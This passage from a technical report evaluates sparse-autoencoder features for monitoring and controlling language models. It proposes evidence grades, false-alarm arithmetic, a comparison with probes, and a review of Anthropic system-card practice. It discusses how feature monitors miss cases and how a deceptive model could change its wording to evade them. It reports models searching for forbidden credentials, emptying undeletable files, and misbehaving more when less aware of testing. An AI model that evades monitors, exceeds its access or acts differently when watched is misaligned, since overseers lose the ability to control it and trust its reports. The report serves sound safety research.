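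The ordinary dictionary did poorly partly because of how the test scored its features. A token-level feature can cross its threshold at any token, so it has several hundred chances per passage. When Wang and colleagues averaged the ordinary feature's strengths over 128 tokens and reset the threshold, it rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the originals. Anyone comparing token-level and chunk-level features should make this adjustment first.

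### Finding the other half of a document

The retrieval test measures whether a dictionary can match two passages from one document when they share few words. For each passage, Wang and colleagues ranked 749 candidates by how similar their feature strengths were to the passage's. One candidate came from the same document, and the rest were equally long passages from other documents. The matching passages shared at most 10% of their combined distinct words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal dictionary, the best of the token-level designs. Random ranking would succeed 0.7% of the time.

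Cross-Chunk had an advantage because its training loss rewards keeping what neighbouring passages share, which includes more than their subject. Two passages from a French legal contract share a language, register and layout even when they have few words in common, and most of the other candidates would differ in all three. The low word overlap rules out simple word matching, but not matching by language, register or layout. Choosing the other candidates from documents in the same language, genre and format would test meaning better.

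The benefit also varied by subject. Wang and colleagues checked whether papers with similar features belonged to the same scientific field. Cross-Chunk did best overall, but the token-level dictionaries did better in economics and mathematics.

### Averaging a turn or encoding a reasoning step

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each conversation turn. They trained a dictionary on these averages and compared it with a per-token dictionary. They also built a nested dictionary, in which half of the features reconstruct the turn average and the full set reconstructs each token's activations.

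| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Right text found among ten | Coverage comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 | 70.6% | 31.5% |

*Errors are relative to the activation's squared length, so an output of zero would score 1. The last two columns use each feature's highest strength in the turn for the per-token dictionary and its summed strength for the nested one.*

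For the last two columns, a language model read the labels of the active features. In one task it picked the text that matched the labels, and in the other it chose which of two lists of labels described a text more completely. Per-token labels were better for identifying a text because they included its unusual details, while turn-averaged labels described it more fully. The nested dictionary reconstructed both averages and tokens well, but its labels did poorly on both tasks.

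The judge compared the labels with a 24-part summary that covers tone, structure and language as well as content, so a fuller description isn't necessarily more semantic. For example, one turn-averaged feature is labeled "Structured outlines with Roman numeral hierarchical sections", which describes a layout.

Another feature is labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". It was active on the claim that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Per-token features responded to the digits but not to the mistake. A matched negative would be the same sentence with the correct answer, 88. If the feature also fires on that sentence, it detects the puzzle rather than the error.

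Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, encoded one reasoning step at a time. Their encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one, and a decoder has to write out the current step from the earlier ones and a few active features. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid \text{earlier steps, features}, t_{<i}) + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

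where $t_1,\dots,t_L$ are the tokens of the step and $t_{<i}$ are those before token $i$. The decoder already has the earlier steps, so the features only need to supply what is new. But the loss scores the exact words, and the features learned a great deal about them. On school mathematics problems, they predicted the length of a step with an error of about 2 tokens, where always guessing the average gave an error of 28. They also narrowed the first token to the equivalent of 3 or 4 equally likely choices, down from 61.

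The same features predicted whether a step was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 70% for always giving the more common answer. On harder problems, features from an ordinary token-level dictionary did slightly better than either step-level version. Reading more text at once therefore does not remove surface form if the training still rewards reproducing the wording. Yang and colleagues also built the encoder from separate small language models, so its features may not exist in the model a researcher wants to monitor.

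### When style lasts as long as meaning

The temporal and chunk-level designs use persistence as a proxy for meaning, but persistent features are often not semantic, and semantic features are often not persistent. Surface properties such as formal style, language or a numbered layout can last for pages, while a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence at one token. Der and colleagues also observe that conceptual features in per-token dictionaries often fire at scattered positions, a pattern that the temporal loss discourages.

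Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data. Some of the temporal features that differed most had relevant labels, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, including "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", tracked answer length, which averaged 49 tokens for rejected answers and 38 for preferred ones. The length difference is useful to know about, but anyone who treated the second group of features as signs of harm would be detecting long, formal answers instead.

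The labelling procedure can hide such mistakes. Wang and colleagues instruct the labelling model not to look for a trigger token, and they allow a label to name a style as well as a topic. The census is stricter about phrases, markup and punctuation, but its surface rules don't mention tone or register. A feature for promotional writing could therefore count as semantic. To rule this out, a researcher can write the same content in several styles and different content in one style, then compare the feature's strength across them.

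The evidence also depends heavily on language models as judges. Der and colleagues ran the coverage test in four ways, using two judging models, each with and without the beginning of its answer written for it. The turn-averaged dictionary's share of wins ranged from 49.1% to 83.1%, though they discarded the lowest result as unreliable. A numerical comparison of label meanings also favoured turn-averaging, but a language model had written those labels. Wang and colleagues' census relies on a single judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so human ratings of a few hundred features from the census would be useful.

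### Losing location and useful form

A chunk-level feature shows that something is present in a passage but not where. On single tokens, the turn-averaged dictionary has an error of 1.799, which is worse than outputting zero. Brief content can disappear, since a ten-token threat makes up only 2% of the average over a 512-token passage. Shorter passages reduce this problem but increase the influence of individual words.

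A dictionary trained to predict the neighbouring passage may also drop information about events that happen only once. A lie in one paragraph, for example, may not help predict the next. Mean-Chunk is safer for such events because it is trained to reconstruct its own passage.

Users sometimes need features for surface form, such as phone numbers, code syntax or a change of script. A dictionary that averages these away or moves them into a table may have no feature for them. A per-token dictionary on the same layer can cover those cases, and a chunk-level one can be used alongside it for topics and longer patterns.

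## Deciding whether a feature may be used for monitoring or control

How much evidence a feature needs depends on how people will use it and how much harm a mistake could do. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about prediction and control, as well as for labels. For a claim that a feature predicts something, they count a correlation on training data as weak evidence, and a good result on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline, as moderate. Their top grade also requires tests on other kinds of data and checks for confounding and leaked answers. For a claim that editing a feature controls a task, a few selected successes are weak evidence, and the top grade requires matched baselines and tests for side effects. The grades contain no numbers and do not require separate results for each rendering.

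### A graded standard

The standard in the table adds both. Its three grades and all its numerical limits are new proposals in this report. The tests come from published work, such as Heap and colleagues' null dictionaries, Campbell and Fiske's comparisons across methods, and the equal-sized edits that Lee and colleagues used as controls.

| Use | What the feature needs |
|---|---|
| Exploration | A written claim that names the concept, the renderings it covers and the surface rivals |
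| Monitoring | The evidence for exploration, plus scores that repeat when only irrelevant details change (correlation of at least 0.8), a better result than 99 of 100 null features with similar token entropy, a miss rate for each rendering, and a false-alarm rate for each type of matched negative |
| Control | The evidence for monitoring, plus an edit that changes the intended behaviour more than equally large edits to other features, still works when the cue words are blocked, and leaves unrelated tasks intact |

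The operator sets the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate before testing. No single limit would suit both a program that sorts customer mail and one that shuts down an AI agent.

A surface-form feature can meet the standard for use in monitoring or control, because the standard is whether a feature fits the claim made about it, and a claim about wording is as legitimate as one about meaning.

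Requiring the monitoring evidence before using a feature for control is the most debatable choice. Misses and false alarms matter directly when removing or amplifying a feature, but not when steering, which doesn't depend on the feature firing. Someone who only wants to steer could skip the monitoring tests, but should then describe the direction by its measured effects instead of the feature's label.

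### How many alarms are real

A monitor for a rare concept can have low error rates and still raise mostly false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of passages that contain the concept, $d$ the share of those that the feature detects, and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 passages contains the concept. The table shows the results for 100,000 passages, 100 of which contain it. The detection rates are those Karne found at layer 53 for English paraphrases and Serbian Cyrillic, and the false-alarm rates are assumptions.

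| Situation | Detection | False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 1% | 93 | 999 | 8.5% |
| English, with a common cue that triggers the feature | 92.7% | 5% | 93 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Another script | 65.4% | 1% | 65 | 999 | 6.1% |

At 8.5% precision, a reviewer reads about 12 flagged passages to find one real case. That may be acceptable for a small review team, but a program that blocked every flagged passage would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. If a cue such as "wait" occurs in 5% of passages and activates the feature, the reviewer would read about 55 flagged passages for each real case.

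When the script changes, precision falls only slightly, from 8.5% to 6.1%, but missed cases rise from 7 to 35 in every 100. An operator who checks only the alarms would probably not notice this increase.

At 92.7% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also causes more misses. Another option is to run a second check on the flagged passages. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false alarms, about 88 real cases and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 64%. This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the feature. A language model that also treats "wait" as a sign of backtracking would remove far fewer false alarms.

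### How many test cases are enough

If a feature's true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature misses none of 300 real cases, its miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, showing that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negative passages without an alarm. Somebody also has to check that those passages are negative, because a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three real cases if the concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, and a correct alarm on any of them would look like an error.

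To have an 80% chance of no misses in 300 cases, a feature needs a true miss rate of about 0.07%, and few published features come close. An operator who can accept a miss rate of 10% can allow up to 21 misses in 300 cases and still have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%.

The cases must also be independent. If a researcher writes 100 stories in three versions each, and the feature succeeds or fails on all versions of a story together, the 300 passages provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. If the feature never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is then 3% instead of 1%.

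Screening many features on the same passages risks approving some by luck. Of 20 features whose true miss rates are exactly at the limit, about one will pass. Requiring one feature to pass in every rendering does not add to this risk, because each extra requirement makes a mistaken approval less likely.

### A record for one feature

A written record shows other people which tests a feature passed and what the evidence doesn't cover. The record below is for an invented feature. An online shop wants to use it to send refund requests to the right team and to stop its AI assistant from promising refunds in its replies. Percentages in brackets are upper limits at 95% confidence.

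| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 20,417, layer 20, with the versions of the model and the dictionary |
| Claim | Fires when a customer asks for money back |
| Renderings covered | English prose and bulleted lists |
| Surface rivals | The word "refund", list layout, an angry tone |
| Rule for "active" | Highest strength in the message above 12, a threshold chosen on other messages |
| Limits set in advance | Misses 10% in each rendering; false alarms 5% on each type of matched negative and 1% on ordinary mail |
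| Repeat with new names and order numbers | Correlation 0.91 |
| Null comparison | Balanced accuracy 0.97; best of 100 null features 0.61 |
| Misses, prose with "refund" | 6 of 300 (3.9%) |
| Misses, prose without "refund" | 15 of 300 (7.6%) |
| Misses, lists | 12 of 300 (6.4%) |
| False alarms, question about the refund policy | 5 of 300 (3.5%) |
| False alarms, "a replacement, not a refund" | 8 of 300 (4.8%) |
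| False alarms, thanks for a refund already paid | 3 of 300 (2.6%) |
| False alarms, ordinary mail without a request | 12 of 3,000 (0.6%) |
| Other languages | Not tested |
| Replies that promise a refund, in any words | 60 of 200 unedited, 55 with the feature removed, 49 to 63 with equally large edits to 20 other features |
| Replies that contain "refund" | 58 of 200 unedited, 9 with the feature removed |
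| Decision | Approved for monitoring English mail; rejected for control |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of requests detected and the share of matched negatives rejected. Most of the evidence that the feature doesn't just detect the word "refund" comes from messages that ask for money back without using the word and from negatives that contain it. The tests don't rule out that the feature responds to an angry tone, because none of them varied tone while keeping the request the same. The shop should add angry complaints that ask for a replacement before it relies on the feature for difficult customers.

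If 1% of the shop's mail contains a request and the three renderings are equally common, about 71% of the alarms will be correct. If only 0.1% of the mail contains a request, the share of correct alarms falls to about 19% with the same feature.

The edit fails because the assistant stops using the word but still makes the promise, writing "we'll return your money" instead. Some of the comparison edits reduce the number of promises more. The feature is still approved for monitoring, because that approval depends only on when the feature fires.

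A feature's approval should lapse when the model changes. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. A new prompt template or a new source of mail is also a reason to repeat the tests.

### Is good prediction enough for a monitor?

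A surface feature can be a good monitor for text with stable wording, because a monitor only has to predict. If "wait" appears in 90% of the passages where a model backtracks, and rarely elsewhere, a detector for the word catches 90% of the cases, however the feature is labeled. Messages that customers create from a fixed form have stable wording, so a surface feature may be the easiest way to monitor them well.

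The monitor becomes unreliable when the model's wording changes. A new version of the model might reason more tersely, or a developer might block "wait" to save tokens. If the word then accompanies only 30% of the backtracking, the monitor misses the other 70%. Because it also raises fewer alarms, the operator may conclude that the model has stopped backtracking.

Checking a random sample of unflagged passages would be a slow way to find missed cases. In the English example with 1% false alarms, about 1 in 13,500 unflagged passages is a missed case. It is more practical to keep a set of passages known to contain the concept, add new wordings regularly, and run the monitor on the set after every change.

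A deceptive model may change its wording on purpose, and training can unintentionally have a similar effect. If a developer penalised a model whenever a "deception" feature fired, the model could learn to avoid the phrases that trigger the feature while continuing to deceive. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its features had revealed, but never used the activations as a direct training signal.

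### Comparison with supervised probes

If someone already knows which concept to look for, a supervised probe is often a better detector than a dictionary feature. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests, classifiers trained on dictionary features of Gemma-2-9B did not outperform those trained on the raw activations, even when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. In AxBench, which covers 500 concepts, four methods detected concepts better than the dictionary did, including a standard probe and a simple prompt to a language model.

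Peng and colleagues suggest that this happens because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. But a simpler representation can help a classifier learn from few examples even if it has lost some information, so the tests with scarce data are more informative.

Some studies found an advantage for dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. One positive study compared dictionary classifiers with classifiers that read the raw activation only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added raw-activation classifiers that could use every token, the apparent advantage of features pooled over the whole text shrank. Both studies pooled features in some form, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

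CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering the language of a model's output, provides a direct comparison for control. On a combined score for language and relevance, a direction computed from raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two directions acted on different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the dictionary alone.

For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe and giving the probe and the dictionary search the same number of labels. The equal number of labels is easy to overlook, but it matters because searching a dictionary for the feature that best separates labelled passages is also a form of supervision.

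Probes can also learn surface cues, such as the word "lied" if every deceptive passage in the training set contains it. Anthropic built one probe for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) from a single pair of sentences. One described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that steering with the probe's direction may also make the model friendlier and more conversational.

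A probe therefore needs the same renderings and matched negatives as a feature, with probes trained on shuffled labels in place of the null dictionary. A probe has the practical advantage that its developer can add the passages it got wrong to the training set and retrain it. A feature in a finished dictionary is fixed, so the operator can only move the threshold or choose another feature. After retraining, the probe needs new kinds of negatives, since its training data now includes the old ones.

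### Should dictionaries be used only for discovery?

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher specifies the concept in advance, and that dictionaries do better when the task is to find the concept. In one study they describe, researchers trained a dictionary on news headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses held up in statistical tests than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

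An unreliable feature does less damage when it is used to generate hypotheses, because the researcher can test each hypothesis and discard the feature. Suppose a feature is labelled "protest", and headlines that activate it attract more readers. Annotators can mark which headlines are about protest and check the link directly. If the feature really fires on headlines that begin with "Why", the annotated data will show no effect of protest, and the researcher will drop the hypothesis. Because of the wrong label, though, the researcher never learns that "Why" headlines do well.

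Surface features can themselves be useful discoveries. A comparison of two versions of the open model OLMo 2 found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". An evaluator working from a list of concepts would probably not have thought to test for this.

Annotation offers less protection when the claim is about the model's internal processing. In another example, a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Annotating the poem can't confirm that the model planned the rhyme, so the researchers had to intervene on the features, which goes beyond what the exploration grade covers.

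Peng and colleagues do not rule out other uses, and point to improving results for known concepts, particularly where cost matters. A team can also combine the methods, for example by using a dictionary to find an unexpected behaviour, collecting labelled passages for it, and training a probe to detect it.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tried dictionary features on Claude Opus 4.6 as one of several practical tools for investigating behaviour. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic describes using them for monitoring on a large scale during training:

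1. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
2. Researchers regularly sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
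4. People read the most concerning clusters.

The percentile rule fixes the number of alarms but doesn't measure how many are correct. On text like the calibration set, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts, so twenty features that fired independently would together flag about 18%. Fiction and reading material had to be removed, which suggests that some features followed the topic of a text more than the model's own conduct. Anthropic's account of this monitoring includes examples of what it found, but no miss or false-alarm rates.

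The examples show that the method could find things worth knowing. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired when the model emptied files that it couldn't delete because a bug had left the deletion tool out of the training task. The activation was useful whether or not the label was accurate, because a person then read the transcript. A feature used this way is a search tool, and the exploration grade is roughly the right standard for it.

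A steering experiment in the same card shows why control needs separate evidence. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" sharply reduced the searching because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Steering the feature in the opposite direction also reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. The feature's label did not predict the direction of these effects, so a record for control should state the direction and range of strengths tested.

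By June 2026 Anthropic was using trained probes for the first stage of monitoring Claude Mythos 5, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. It also tried, but failed, to use dictionaries to measure whether the model was aware of being graded. Anthropic suggests that the dictionaries may have lacked the relevant features, or its method of interpreting features may have been inadequate.

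The June card also contains something close to a test of convergent evidence. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, with the model's own answers to a follow-up question, and with a natural language autoencoder, a system that turns activations into short written descriptions. Each measure separated tests from real use and gave higher values for more suspicious scenarios. Across transcripts, however, the correlations between the three were positive but small. Any one of them could have looked valid if Anthropic had reported it alone. The correlations cannot show whether evaluation awareness has several parts or some of the measures are poor.

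Anthropic suppressed three directions for evaluation awareness and, as controls, five directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing one of the awareness directions clearly increased misbehaviour and reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Suppressing some of the controls changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, which weakens the evidence that reduced evaluation awareness caused the increase. The controls had no consistent effect on mentions of testing.

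The white-box review in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on the natural language autoencoder and did not mention dictionary features. A Claude-based investigator examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. That concern applies here too, and human review only partly addresses it. The reviewers saw only what the system passed on, so they could catch its false alarms but not its misses.
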